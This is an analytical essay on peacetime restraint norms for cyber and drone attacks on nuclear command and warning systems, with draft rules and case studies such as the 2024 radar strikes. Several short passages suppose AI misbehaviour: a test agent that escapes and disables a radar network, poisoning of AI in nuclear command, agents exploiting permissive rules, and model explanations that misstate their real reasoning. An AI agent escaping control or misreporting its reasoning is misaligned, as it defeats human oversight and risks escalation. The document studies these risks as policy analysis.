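A numerical threshold for campaigns of small disruptions would do less harm if crossing it triggered a duty to consult. For example, if disruptions exceeded 500,000 customer-hours in 30 days, the victim could demand a meeting and the accused state would have to explain its actions. Poland could similarly call its allies together without first proving an armed attack. An attacker who stopped at 499,000 would avoid the meeting but gain nothing else.

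## Attacks on command systems

A restraint norm has to be based on what the target does, as well as on the reversibility and scale of the operation. Jamming one radar for twenty minutes is trivial by the last two measures, because it affects a single system, breaks nothing and ends when the jamming stops. But if the radar is there to detect nuclear missiles, its owners may spend those twenty minutes wondering whether a nuclear attack has begun.

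A command system is the set of sensors, networks and decision centres a state uses to direct its forces. The part that serves nuclear weapons, including early warning, is called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

### What NC3 consists of

American doctrine divides NC3 into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, managing the forces and directing them. In a missile attack on the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines within a minute or two, and ground radars would pick up the missiles later, as they rose above the horizon. Officers would judge whether the warning was real, the president would confer with advisers, and any order to retaliate would travel by radio, cable and satellite to crews in silos, bombers and submarines. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from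 a submarine near the coast can take less than fifteen minutes.

An attacker can interfere with a command system by hiding a real attack, faking one or blocking orders. Timing is especially important because a state may be able to manage without missile warning for only a few minutes. Twenty minutes of jamming could therefore count as irreversible even though every component still works.

Warning systems overlap, partly so that one sensor can check another. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, and ground radars then showed nothing. If someone had blinded those radars that night, Soviet officers would have had no radar data to check the satellite warning against.

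Automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). Newer AI creates new targets. Jiang (2025) warns in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that attackers could poison the data that such systems analyse. The system might then misread a crisis long after the intruder had left.

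### How alarming is an outage?

How a government interprets an outage depends on what it expected beforehand. Suppose an enemy about to launch nuclear missiles would first blind a certain radar nine times out of ten, and the radar goes dark for other reasons in one hour out of every thousand. On a quiet day, officials might put the chance of a nuclear attack in the next hour at one in a million. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, an outage would raise that chance to about one in 1,100. During a war between nuclear powers, they might start at one in a thousand, and the same outage would raise the chance to about 47 percent.

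These numbers are invented, and no government would decide this by formula. But the example illustrates why interference that is tolerable in peacetime could be extremely dangerous in a war.

They also show that a norm against interference, by making outages rarer, would give governments fewer occasions to panic but make each remaining outage more alarming. If armies jammed this radar often enough to darken it for one hour in ten, an outage during the same war would leave the estimated chance of nuclear attack below 1 percent. The norm is probably still worthwhile, because a radar that is dark a tenth of the time can't reassure governments.

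### Acton's entanglement argument

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, explained in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) how a conventional war could cause such an alarm without anyone intending a nuclear threat. Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they depend on the same satellites, radars or networks. For instance, the American satellites that would detect a nuclear attack also spot conventional missiles and help interceptors find them. An enemy in a conventional war therefore has good reason to disable the satellites, to help its own conventional missiles get through. Officers in Washington could mistake that attack for the start of a nuclear strike.

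Acton describes other dangers besides misreading the attack. A government that knew the attack was conventional might still worry that it could no longer limit the damage if the war later turned nuclear. It might also fear that its nuclear forces would soon be unable to retaliate. In any of these cases, it might issue nuclear threats, disperse its weapons or, at worst, use them before it lost the ability to. The enemy would see those moves without knowing the reason for them.

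Sun Chenghao, in his response to Sisson, considers it often infeasible to separate nuclear and conventional systems, because many missiles, bombers and satellite channels serve both missions. Jiang extends the problem to commercial satellites. Satellite internet connects space and computer networks, so an intruder who breaks into a ground station might reach nuclear command from there. He also thinks jamming and lasers are particularly dangerous in a crisis because their reversible, hard-to-attribute effects make them suitable for "probing attacks", so reversible weapons aren't always safer against these targets.

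The weakest part of Acton's argument is the step from worry to action. A leader who fears losing a warning radar also knows that launching first would bring nuclear retaliation, which is a strong reason to wait. No war between major nuclear powers has tested which fear would be stronger, but Russia's war in Ukraine offers a partial test.

### The strikes on Russian early-warning radars

On 23 May 2024 drones hit the early-warning station with two large Voronezh radars near Armavir in southern Russia. Three days later a drone attacked another Voronezh station near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. A source in Ukraine's military intelligence claimed the Orsk attack and said the drone had flown about 1,800 kilometres.

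Satellite images of Armavir showed debris and apparent damage at one of the two radars, but outside analysts could not establish whether it went out of service or for how long. They also could not confirm any damage at Orsk. AI does not feature in the public accounts of either attack, and hitting the radars would hardly have required it, because they are fixed and the size of large buildings.

Ukraine and the United States disagreed about what the radars were for. A Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that they monitored Ukraine's military activity. An American official told the paper that the radars had not supported Russia's war, and worried that Moscow would think its nuclear deterrent was under attack. Acton describes this ambiguity, though here it divided two partners.

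Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine, in force at the time of the Armavir strike, already contained a version of condition (c), on attacks that would disrupt a response by its nuclear forces. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former head of the Russian space agency, blamed Washington for the strike and warned that strategic security among the nuclear powers could collapse. But Russia did not use nuclear weapons. It had begun an exercise with tactical nuclear weapons two days before the strike, so the exercise can't have been a reply.

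### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones, by its own count. It had hidden them in wooden cabins on trucks, which drivers parked near the airfields. The cabin roofs then opened and the drones took off. They did most of their damage at Olenya, in the Arctic, and Belaya, in Siberia.

The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including 34 percent of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers. American officials told Reuters they estimated that up to 20 aircraft were hit and about 10 destroyed. Russia's Defence Ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire.

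According to the SBU, pilots steered the drones over mobile-phone networks, and AI software took over when a drone lost its signal. The software followed a planned route to an assigned target, where the warhead went off automatically. According to Ukrainian accounts, engineers trained the software on old Soviet bombers in a museum. No independent source has established how many drones needed the software. If the SBU's description is right, people chose the targets and the software took over when the signal was lost, much as on the front line.

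Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump by telephone that Russia would have to respond. On 6 June Russia fired more than 400 drones and 40 missiles at Ukraine, all of them conventional, and its Defence Ministry called this a reply to Ukrainian "terrorist acts".

Most of the targets were bombers, not command systems. The SBU also claimed to have hit two A-50s, radar planes used to direct air battles, but satellite images suggested that neither was in flying condition. The bombers were entangled in another way, because some of the aircraft firing conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities also belong to Russia's nuclear forces. The operation also fits Russia's declared conditions poorly. Condition (e) concerns aircraft and drones that cross the border after taking off, but these drones crossed it in trucks. Condition (c) comes closer, if a bomber base counts as infrastructure that the nuclear forces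 need in order to respond.

### What the absence of escalation shows

These attacks show that striking a warning radar or a nuclear-capable bomber does not automatically bring a nuclear reply. They are much weaker evidence of how large the risk is. If Armavir, Orsk and Spider's Web had each carried an independent one-in-ten chance of nuclear use, which a government would consider intolerable, there would still have been a 73 percent chance that none led to it. Outsiders also can't see how seriously Russian leaders discussed other options.

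More importantly, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian officers would have had to suspect the United States to fear that the radars were being blinded ahead of a nuclear strike. Russia also kept its other radars, its missile silos and its submarines. If the United States attacked Chinese warning systems during a war over Taiwan, China would be facing a nuclear-armed attacker and might have fewer radars and nuclear forces left to reassure it.

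The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a better test in one respect, because both countries have nuclear weapons. India struck Pakistan's Nur Khan air base, which is close to the headquarters that manages the Pakistani nuclear arsenal. Neither side used nuclear weapons, and the fighting stopped the same day. But India did not hit the headquarters itself, so the episode is little evidence of how Pakistan would have responded if it had.

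### The wording of the proposals

Governments have not yet agreed to leave one another's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems alone, and their commitments so far are much more limited. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). American and Chinese experts had already agreed on the same principle in their unofficial dialogue, according to Brookings (2025).

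The statement covers only the *decision to use* nuclear weapons. It does not mention the sensors and analysis that inform the decision, or anything one state does to the other's systems. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further for US forces, with a commitment, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. "Informing" includes warning and intelligence, where an attacker would most likely interfere.

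"Human control" is also undefined. Participants at a workshop summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI X Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) noted that four of the five major nuclear powers had made similar political statements, but found no agreement on what those statements mean in practice. Because the declared policies of China, India and the United States are unclear, SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, uses official and technical sources to try to work out where these countries apply such control. The Chinese account of the September 2026 meeting between Xi and Trump includes the statement that "AI must be kept under human control", which is even less specific and applies to far more than nuclear weapons.

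In his response to Sisson, Colin Kahl suggests that the United States and China pledge "not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control, and communications". The pledge has no exception for operations that a person approves and, unlike his separate pledge on human authorisation for weapons, is not limited to peacetime. It covers only interference that uses AI, so an officer who jams a radar with ordinary equipment does not break it. Kahl does not define "interfere".

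In September 2026, Melanie Sisson and Fudan University's Tianjiao Jiang made further proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. As Reuters summarises them in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants humans to keep "sole authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks" on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure, and Jiang wants red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or "autonomously attacking nuclear command systems", as well as protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

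The word "initiate" is ambiguous. An officer who gives a team of AI agents a goal and goes home has initiated the attack, even if the agents then spend three days choosing what to disable. It is unclear whether Jiang's "autonomously" covers those three days, since a person started the operation. He evidently sees this problem, because he also asks for a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

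| Operation against a warning radar | Kahl's pledge | Sisson's rule | Jiang's red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test agent escapes and disables the radar's network | Unclear, because nobody chose to "use" AI | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| An officer orders an AI agent to disable the network | Forbids it | Permits it | Unclear |
| An officer disables the network with ordinary malware | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it |
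| A pilot flies a drone without AI into the radar | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it |

The Biden–Xi statement covers none of the four. In an earlier text, Jiang asked both countries to explore "refraining from attacking each other's AI systems within NC3", including by data poisoning. This restraint depends on AI's role in the target, so it would cover ordinary malware aimed at an AI system that analyses radar data. It would not cover an older radar that uses no AI, although losing that radar could be just as frightening.

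### Interference and autonomous interference

A ban on autonomous interference with command systems forbids only one way of causing the effect that a ban on all interference would forbid. The dangers Acton describes all follow from losing the system, whether a person or a program chose the target, so a norm against autonomous attacks alone would leave most of them in place. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* likewise concludes that escalation depends on effects on the ground, whether or not a system uses AI. That conclusion is based on interviews, a workshop and invented scenarios, so it is informed opinion rather than a finding about real crises.

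There is still a case for the narrower ban, because it addresses operations that no government wanted, such as a military version of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and is easier for armed forces to accept. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads US Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that his command was using AI agents for attack as well as defence. He said that all of the agents' work had a human in the loop "right now", but that the command was deciding which tasks they could do alone (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026)). A command in that position could adopt Sisson's rule immediately, whereas Kahl's pledge would require it to stop using its newest tools against NC3.

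Kahl's pledge would also become more restrictive as AI use spreads, without anyone amending it. If AI becomes part of nearly every cyber operation, a promise not to use AI against NC3 will amount to a promise not to attack NC3 through networks at all. Governments might then argue that their software isn't AI, a claim outsiders could hardly check.

A serious risk of the narrower ban is that "Only humans may attack nuclear command systems" can be read as permission for humans to do so. Drafters can avoid this by forbidding the disruption of NC3 by any means and requiring a person to approve each entry by software into an NC3 network. The prohibition would address the victim's fear, and the approval requirement would address accidents, including those during spying.

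### Spying that looks like preparation

Suppose engineers find an intruder in the network that carries a country's radar data, but the intruder has changed nothing. Reading the data requires much the same access as corrupting it in a crisis, and a spy can switch from one to the other within minutes. Officials in the victim state would be reckless to assume that the intruder is only spying.

American officials accuse Chinese groups such as Volt Typhoon of preparing for sabotage. According to Jiang, China's Ministry of State Security, for its part, said in October 2025 that it had evidence of American intrusions, going back to 2022, at the centre that keeps China's national time. He also describes Chinese concern about American plans to stop missiles before launch ("left of launch") by disabling their electronics or breaking into command networks. Given that concern, a discovered intrusion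 looks like preparation for such an attack.

Banning espionage against NC3 outright would remove the ambiguity, but major powers would not comply. They want to know whether a rival is preparing to launch, and good intelligence can calm a crisis as well as inflame it. (It can also help a state plan a disarming strike, so one shouldn't make too much of the calming effect.)

Requiring a person to approve every entry is more realistic. It would leave spying possible but make it slower and rarer, and it would keep out agents that might alter something by mistake. Because it would not help the victim tell a spy from a saboteur, a government that finds an intruder in its warning network should be able to demand an explanation without first proving hostile intent.

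### Command systems as lawful targets

No serious military will sign a norm that protects all command systems, because an enemy's headquarters, radars and military networks are lawful targets in wartime, and attacking them often kills fewer people than destroying the forces they direct. The Atlantic Council's *Information fires* calls countering an adversary's command, surveillance and targeting systems a critical priority for the American military, and urges it to build an advantage before any conflict starts.

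This defeats a broad norm but not one limited to NC3. States can agree to spare targets that the law lets them attack, and they have often done so in arms control. The difficulty is how much military advantage they must give up. If Ukraine had spared the bombers that were attacking its cities, Russia would have had a sanctuary from which to continue. Ukraine would have given up much less by sparing the radars at Armavir and Orsk, if the American official was right about what they did. If the Ukrainian official was right, it would have given up a real advantage, but probably still a smaller one than by sparing the bombers.

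A norm should therefore protect the systems used to detect a nuclear attack or send nuclear orders, but not the weapons themselves. It would cover warning radars but not most of the aircraft hit in Operation Spider's Web. Bombers also matter to nuclear stability, but a country being bombed daily could never respect a ban on attacking them, and its violations would soon discredit the rest of the norm.

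### What a list would reveal

A planner can't avoid a system without knowing that it belongs to NC3, but a state that identifies its nuclear command systems also gives its enemies a list of targets. This matters less for systems that are already easy to find, such as the Voronezh radars, whose locations are publicly known, and warning satellites, which amateur astronomers track. But the routes of buried cables and the locations of the backup command posts that leaders would use after an attack are among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets.

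India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992 under an agreement not to attack them, which shows that bitter rivals can sustain such exchanges for decades. But the lists cover facilities such as reactors and fuel plants, and neither country would add its command bunkers.

States could list only the systems that rivals can already see and protect the rest by function, for instance "any network that carries orders to nuclear forces". But an attacker who disables an unlisted cable could plausibly claim, sometimes truthfully, that it did not know the cable carried such orders. A state that wanted better protection for a particular system could choose to reveal it privately to the rival it worried about most.

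### Mixing protected and unprotected functions

A norm that protects any satellite carrying nuclear orders would reward states for entangling nuclear and conventional communications, which makes attacks on command systems dangerous. A state could put its ordinary military traffic on the same satellite and claim protection for everything. Its enemy would then have to leave the satellite alone while it relayed orders to tanks and drones, or disable it and be accused of attacking NC3.

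The incentive to mix nuclear and conventional command systems is real but easy to exaggerate. States already use the same satellites for both because separate ones are expensive, and they did not need a norm to encourage them. Mixing also exposes the owner's nuclear communications, since every additional user and connection gives an intruder another way in, and an enemy who ignores the norm would disable both functions at once. This makes it a bad choice for a government that fears a first strike, but more attractive to one that cares mostly about winning the conventional war and trusts its enemy to be cautious.

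Jiang proposes that the two countries explore how to tell dual-use nodes apart and avoid attacking those where an attack could lead to misunderstandings. This would protect some dual-use systems, but he doesn't say how an attacker would identify them. A workable rule might give full protection only to systems whose main purpose is nuclear warning or sending nuclear orders, such as the Voronezh radars. It could require national leaders to approve any attack on shared communications satellites and prohibit permanent damage to them. A state that wanted more protection for its nuclear traffic would then have a reason to move it to a separate system.

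Even so, the hardest cases would remain, such as America's missile-warning satellites. The rule would protect them fully because they exist mainly to detect nuclear attack. But they would also help American forces shoot down Chinese conventional missiles in a war over Taiwan, so China would be giving up an important target. China might agree if the United States spared equivalent Chinese systems, but the two countries' satellites and radars differ so much that neither could be sure the exchange was fair.

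## Combining the criteria in one rule

An operation can look harmless by one criterion and dangerous by another, so a restraint norm that uses reversibility, scale and the target's function has to specify how they combine. Drafters can set the line in advance, so planners only check whether an operation crosses it, or they can list the considerations and have someone weigh them in each case.

### Rules and standards

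In law, a rule fixes a line in advance, such as "do not drive faster than 90 kilometres an hour", while a standard tells people to weigh the circumstances, such as "do not drive at an unreasonable speed". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of legal drafting, distinguishes them by when they get their content, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards for a standard. Rules therefore usually take more work to create. Standards take more work to use, because people must work out what they require before acting, and an adjudicator must do so again later. Where people can easily find out what a rule requires, Kaplow expects them to follow it more closely than they would a standard.

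Suppose governments need 1,000 more days of legal work to agree on a rule with definitions and numbers than to agree on a standard, but the rule then saves two days each time a planner checks an operation. The time saved would equal the extra legal work after 500 checks. States that run many cyber operations would reach that number quickly.

Kaplow's comparison assumes that an adjudicator eventually decides what the standard meant, but a soft-law norm may never have an adjudicator. The accusing and accused governments would then each decide for themselves what the standard required, and they would seldom agree. This risk of disagreement is a better reason to prefer a rule here than the saving in legal work.

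Governments and scholars have long had the same disagreement about the law on the use of force. Waxman (2013), in *Regulating Resort to Force*, finds that a preference for fixed rules or flexible standards tends to come with assumptions about what makes international law effective, such as how much it needs outside enforcement. Corten (2013) replies that even defenders of bright lines accept grey zones and some balancing in particular cases. Any rule on hostile operations would also have grey zones and require some balancing, because words like "essential" and "interfere" are themselves flexible standards.

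### Two drafts

Both drafts below are illustrations, not proposals by any government, and both apply only in peacetime.

> **Draft A (illustration).** A state should not carry out an operation against another state that:
>
> (a) irreversibly damages an essential civilian service;
>
> (b) deprives people of services for more than 500,000 person-hours in any 30 days, counting related operations together; or
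>
> (c) interferes with nuclear command, control and communications.

> **Draft B (illustration).** A state should not carry out an operation against another state if the operation's likely effects are unacceptable. Whether they are unacceptable depends on three criteria considered together: how reversible the effects are, how many people and systems they affect and for how long, and whether they reach the target state's military command systems, especially those for its nuclear forces.

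Under Draft A, any one trigger is enough. Person-hours are calculated like customer-hours but count people instead of customers. As before, damage is reversible only if the victim can repair it in time without the attacker's help.

The figure of 500,000 is arbitrary, but the trigger would mean little without a figure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the risk thresholds that AI companies have published. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" describe the right concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

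Draft B works like the Tallinn factors, but with a shorter list. It could borrow a more disciplined method from *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, in which Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose a way to set risk thresholds for such weapons in armed conflict. Assessors estimate how severe and how likely a harm would be, then use a table to combine the two estimates into one of four ratings, from negligible to extreme. If the evidence behind a likelihood is weak, they treat the harm as more likely. Finally, they compare the rating with the risk the community concerned is willing to accept. Blanchard and colleagues would leave that last judgment to a forum of governments, armed forces, humanitarian organisations and others, and they acknowledge that it is hard to say who belongs to a "global community".

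### Four invented operations

- **The port.** A warship jams satellite navigation at a commercial port for two hours. Cranes and pilot boats stop, 4,000 people wait, and work resumes when the jamming ends.
- **The grid.** A software agent wipes the controllers of a regional power grid. 300,000 people lose electricity for six hours, until crews get the substations working by hand.
- **The radar.** Three small drones disable one of a nuclear-armed state's five early-warning radars. Nobody is hurt, and repairs take a month.
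- **The air-defence network.** Malware locks the operators of a country's conventional air defences out of their systems for 90 minutes and then removes itself. No aircraft or missiles follow.

| Operation | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Port | Permits it (8,000 person-hours) | Probably permits it, except in dangerous conditions |
| Grid | Forbids it under (b) (1.8 million person-hours) | Forbids it |
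| Radar | Forbids it under (c) | Unclear |
| Air-defence network | Permits it | Probably forbids it |

"Permits" means only that the draft does not forbid the operation. Existing law may still do so.

The drafts give different results for the port only if conditions change. In fog, with a tanker in the channel, the same two hours of jamming could cause a collision, and a planner applying Draft B would have to consider that risk. Draft A would permit the jamming even if a sailor drowned, as long as the port soon reopened, because none of its triggers covers a death outside an essential service.

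With the radar, Draft A needs only one fact, that the radar warns of nuclear attack. Under Draft B a planner could point out that four other radars still work, that nobody was hurt and that engineers can repair the damage. The table in Blanchard and colleagues shows how a careful assessor might reach the wrong answer. It gives a "major" harm with a likelihood below 20 percent the rating "low", the same as a "light" harm with roughly even odds. A one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war would therefore count as a low risk. Their adjustment for weak evidence would help, since nobody has good evidence about how likely nuclear escalation is, and moving the likelihood up one band changes the rating to "high". (They offer the table as a starting point and did not design it for nuclear crises, so the fault would lie with whoever borrowed it.)

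Draft B handles the air-defence network case better than Draft A. The lockout ends by itself, doesn't deprive civilians of anything and leaves nuclear systems alone, so it meets none of Draft A's triggers. But officers whose air defences have just stopped working have good reason to expect bombers, and they may scramble fighters or fire on whatever is nearby. If the network also feeds data to nuclear warning centres, trigger (c) applies, though the attacker may not know about the connection.

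The drafts agree about the grid partly by luck. If the crews had restored power in one hour and the utility had reinstalled its controllers from good backups, the loss would have been 300,000 person-hours and the damage reversible. Draft A would then have permitted the same act, while Draft B could still forbid it because the attacker had no right to count on fast crews.

### What each draft gets wrong

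Draft A forbids some operations that do little harm. Suppose a state takes a gambling website with three million users offline for fifteen minutes to stop it from spreading malware. That is 750,000 person-hours of disruption, which meets trigger (b), although the users have lost nothing they needed. Trigger (c) would also cover a few seconds of stray radio interference with a warning radar. Draft A also wrongly permits the air-defence lockout, the jamming in fog, the wiping of a well-prepared grid, and any campaign of disruption that stops at 499,000 person-hours.

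The errors of Draft B depend on who applies it. A government planning an operation will tend to permit too much, and a government that has just suffered one will tend to forbid too much. Blanchard and colleagues discuss a formula by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy that makes this visible:

$$W = \frac{I \times w_1}{C \times w_2}$$

Here *I* is how badly an operation interferes with a protected principle, *C* is how important the competing aim is in this case, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the general weights of the principle and the aim. A result above 1 favours the protected principle. If the two general weights are equal in the radar attack, they cancel. The attacker rates the interference at 2 and its own aim at 4, gets 0.5, and goes ahead. The victim rates them at 4 and 2, gets 2, and calls the attack unacceptable. The two sides could reach these scores even if they agreed about every fact.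 Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign numbers to legal principles, partly because people may see the numbers as arbitrary.

The faults of Draft A are easier to repair. Kaplow points out that a law's level of detail is separate from when it gets its content, so drafters can add detail to a crude rule without turning it into a standard. They could limit trigger (b) to essential services, name the wiping of grid controllers as a forbidden act, and add a trigger for disabling a country's air defences. Each addition needs another negotiation, and no list will anticipate everything. For an operation that no trigger covers, such as the jamming in fog, the considerations in Draft B could determine whether the victim may demand consultations. Governments could also use them to judge how serious a violation was.

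### When software applies the draft

Some parts of Draft A work much better than others when software must decide on its own whether its next step would break the norm. The software can avoid listed radar sites and network addresses, so trigger (c) works for the systems on the list. But a substation's controller has no record of how many people will lose power or whether the local hospital has fuel for its generator.

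The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the same difficulty with autonomous weapons in wartime. These weapons match objects against a general profile, such as a shape or radar signature. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces typically use them against objects that are military by nature, including radars. The weapons work poorly against objects that are military only because of how they are being used. A drone that homes in on radar signals could easily find an early-warning radar but have no way to tell it from an ordinary one.

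The ICRC also holds that commanders must be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might make, wherever and whenever it is active, would be lawful. An officer could do something similar with Draft A by checking the area against the list before launch, but with Draft B the officer would have to foresee every balancing decision the software might make.

Checking more systems also raises the chance of a mistake. An officer who wrongly clears one system in a hundred, and checks twenty, has an 18 percent chance of making at least one mistake. An agent with a tenth of that error rate that enters 3,000 systems has a 95 percent chance. Both figures assume that the mistakes are independent. If all the copies of an agent share a flaw, most campaigns will have no mistakes and a few will have hundreds.

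Software would also make fuller use of whatever the draft wrongly permits. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) observe that the laws of war permit attacks on legitimate targets but do not require them, so a soldier can hold back. They argue that autonomous weapons apply force to the full extent the law allows, even if they follow the law better than people do. An officer might leave a neighbour's air defences alone because blinding them in peacetime is foolish. An agent whose goal was to slow the neighbour's response might lock them out every time, since none of Draft A's triggers would prevent it. The agent would apply the draft's mistaken prohibitions just as rigidly, with no exception for the gambling website.

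Draft B changes more fundamentally. Programmers could turn it into scores and cut-offs before launch, and *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* predicts that AI will make some indeterminate elements of targeting law more objective. But the result would again be a rule, one that a single state wrote in private and no other government could read.

Alternatively, a language model could weigh the criteria during the operation. Experiments on legal judgment give some idea of how it might do this. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) found that GPT-4o, released in 2024, followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic a party was, whereas professional judges did the opposite. Changing the model's instructions made no difference. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner, describes another experiment,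 about which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

This is mildly encouraging for Draft A and discouraging for Draft B, which depends on noticing circumstances that no rule mentions. But these experiments supplied the facts in writing, whereas an agent inside a foreign network has to find them, and it has a task to finish as well as a norm to apply. Posner also doubts that the reasons a model gives are the ones behind its decision. A state accused of breaking Draft B could therefore produce its agent's explanation without showing that the agent had weighed the circumstances honestly.

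The safest arrangement is to let software use Draft A to stop an operation but never to approve one. The agent halts if it detects a trigger or cannot rule one out, and otherwise still needs a person's approval to proceed. The state would have to test this safeguard on the kind of network where the agent will operate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the AI industry's evaluations of general capability are a weak substitute for established military testing of whether a system is fit for its purpose.

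### Does autonomy belong in the rule?

In the facts above, a software agent carried out the grid attack, but autonomy is not a criterion in either draft. Drafters who thought it mattered could make it a separate trigger, so that certain autonomous operations would violate the norm regardless of their effects, or an aggravating factor, which would make a violation more serious.

The ICRC's position paper gives the best argument for a separate trigger. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance what it will strike, or exactly when and where. A norm defined by effects therefore gives that person little to comply with at activation, the only point at which they make a decision. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, 2025) adds that weapons using AI for targeting or battlefield decisions carry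 their own risks, including unanticipated escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar environments. But a trigger for all autonomous operations would forbid many harmless ones. Even the ICRC, which wants a binding treaty, would prohibit only unpredictable systems and those that target people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale, and require effective supervision.

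Blanchard and colleagues come closest to treating autonomy as an aggravating factor. They list it as a source of hazard alongside payload, range and mission length, and suggest that a highly unpredictable system with a negligible impact might be acceptable. This view is attractive because it weighs autonomy in proportion to what the software can reach. An agent confined to one substation adds little danger, but one that could spread into the next country's grid makes the same attack far more reckless. But every accused government would claim that a human officer had been at the keyboard, and the victim could rarely prove otherwise.

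The argument for treating autonomy as irrelevant starts with the harm to victims. When an attack wipes a grid's controllers, 300,000 people lose the same six hours of electricity whether an officer or an AI agent carried it out. If autonomy could change the verdict, governments would argue about software instead of damage. The ICRC itself calls the existing laws of war technology-neutral. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons define them too broadly and misunderstand the duty to distinguish civilians from legitimate targets.

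Autonomy should be irrelevant to the triggers in Draft A, because they concern harm and the harm is the same with or without it. It matters before launch, when there is no harm to measure and a norm can regulate only who decides and within what limits. The norm therefore needs the earlier requirement of human authorisation as a separate provision. A state that launched an agent against a foreign grid without authorisation would break this provision even if the agent failed. Making autonomy an aggravating factor would add little to the text, although governments choosing a response will probably be harsher on a state that set no limits at all. The grid attack would break both trigger (b) and the authorisation provision if nobody had authorised the wipe, but only trigger (b) if an officer had authorised it and set its limits.

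## How states could recognise the norm before use

A trigger such as "interferes with nuclear command, control and communications" restrains planners only if they can tell before launch that an operation would meet it. They also need some confidence that the rival interprets it the same way, since few states will observe a limit that they expect the other side not to recognise. Arms-control treaties often address this through inspections, but soft-law norms seldom include them. Drafters of such norms therefore need limits that people would notice without inspections, and ways to build those limits into orders, legal reviews and software before an operation starts.

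### Limits that nobody negotiated

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can coordinate without talking. He asked an informal sample of people in New Haven, Connecticut, where in New York they would go to meet someone if the two had not arranged a place. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They picked the station because they expected the other person to expect it. Such an answer is a focal point. (Trains from New Haven arrive at Grand Central, so people from another town might have chosen differently.)

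Schelling thought that enemies can limit a war through tacit bargaining, in which each side shows by its conduct which limit it is keeping and watches whether the other keeps it too. Poison gas in the Second World War was one of his examples. "No gas" is a simple limit, while "some gas" would have left both sides guessing how much, where and against whom. Rivers, borders and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons also provide simple limits.

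States have more reason to restrain themselves when one limit is obvious. Suppose each of two states values mutual restraint at 4, unrestrained operations at 3 whatever the other does, and restraining itself alone at 0. Each should then restrain itself only if it thinks there is more than a 75 percent chance that its rival will keep the same limit. If four limits look equally natural and each state picks one at random, they will match a quarter of the time, so neither should restrain itself. If one limit stands out so clearly that each state is 90 percent sure the other will keep it, both should restrain themselves.

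Rivals can also disagree about which lines stand out as limits. In October 1950 China warned through the Indian ambassador that it would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the old border between North and South. Washington discounted the warning, American troops crossed, and China entered the war. Although the parallel was very conspicuous, only China treated it as a limit on the war.

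### Which criterion gives an obvious limit?

Reversibility gives states an easily recognised limit only where an operation causes outright destruction. Wreckage is easy to recognise, so "destroy nothing" could work as a tacit limit. But this norm needs to separate effects that the victim can repair in time from effects that it can't, and that distinction depends on backups and generators that the attacker has never seen.

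Limits on scale are harder to recognise, because no number of person-hours stands out from the numbers near it except zero. This is another reason to set the limit at zero wherever states can accept one. For drones, a border can serve as the limit instead of a number. A rule of "no armed drones over a neighbour's territory" resembles Schelling's example of a river as a natural limit, and both sides can monitor compliance by radar.

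Nuclear command systems are the best candidate for an off-limits target that states could recognise in advance, but only some parts of them are easy to identify. People already regard nuclear weapons as different from other weapons, and a large early-warning radar is hard to mistake for anything else. Inside a network, however, states could not tell what is off limits, because a cable carrying nuclear orders looks like any other cable.

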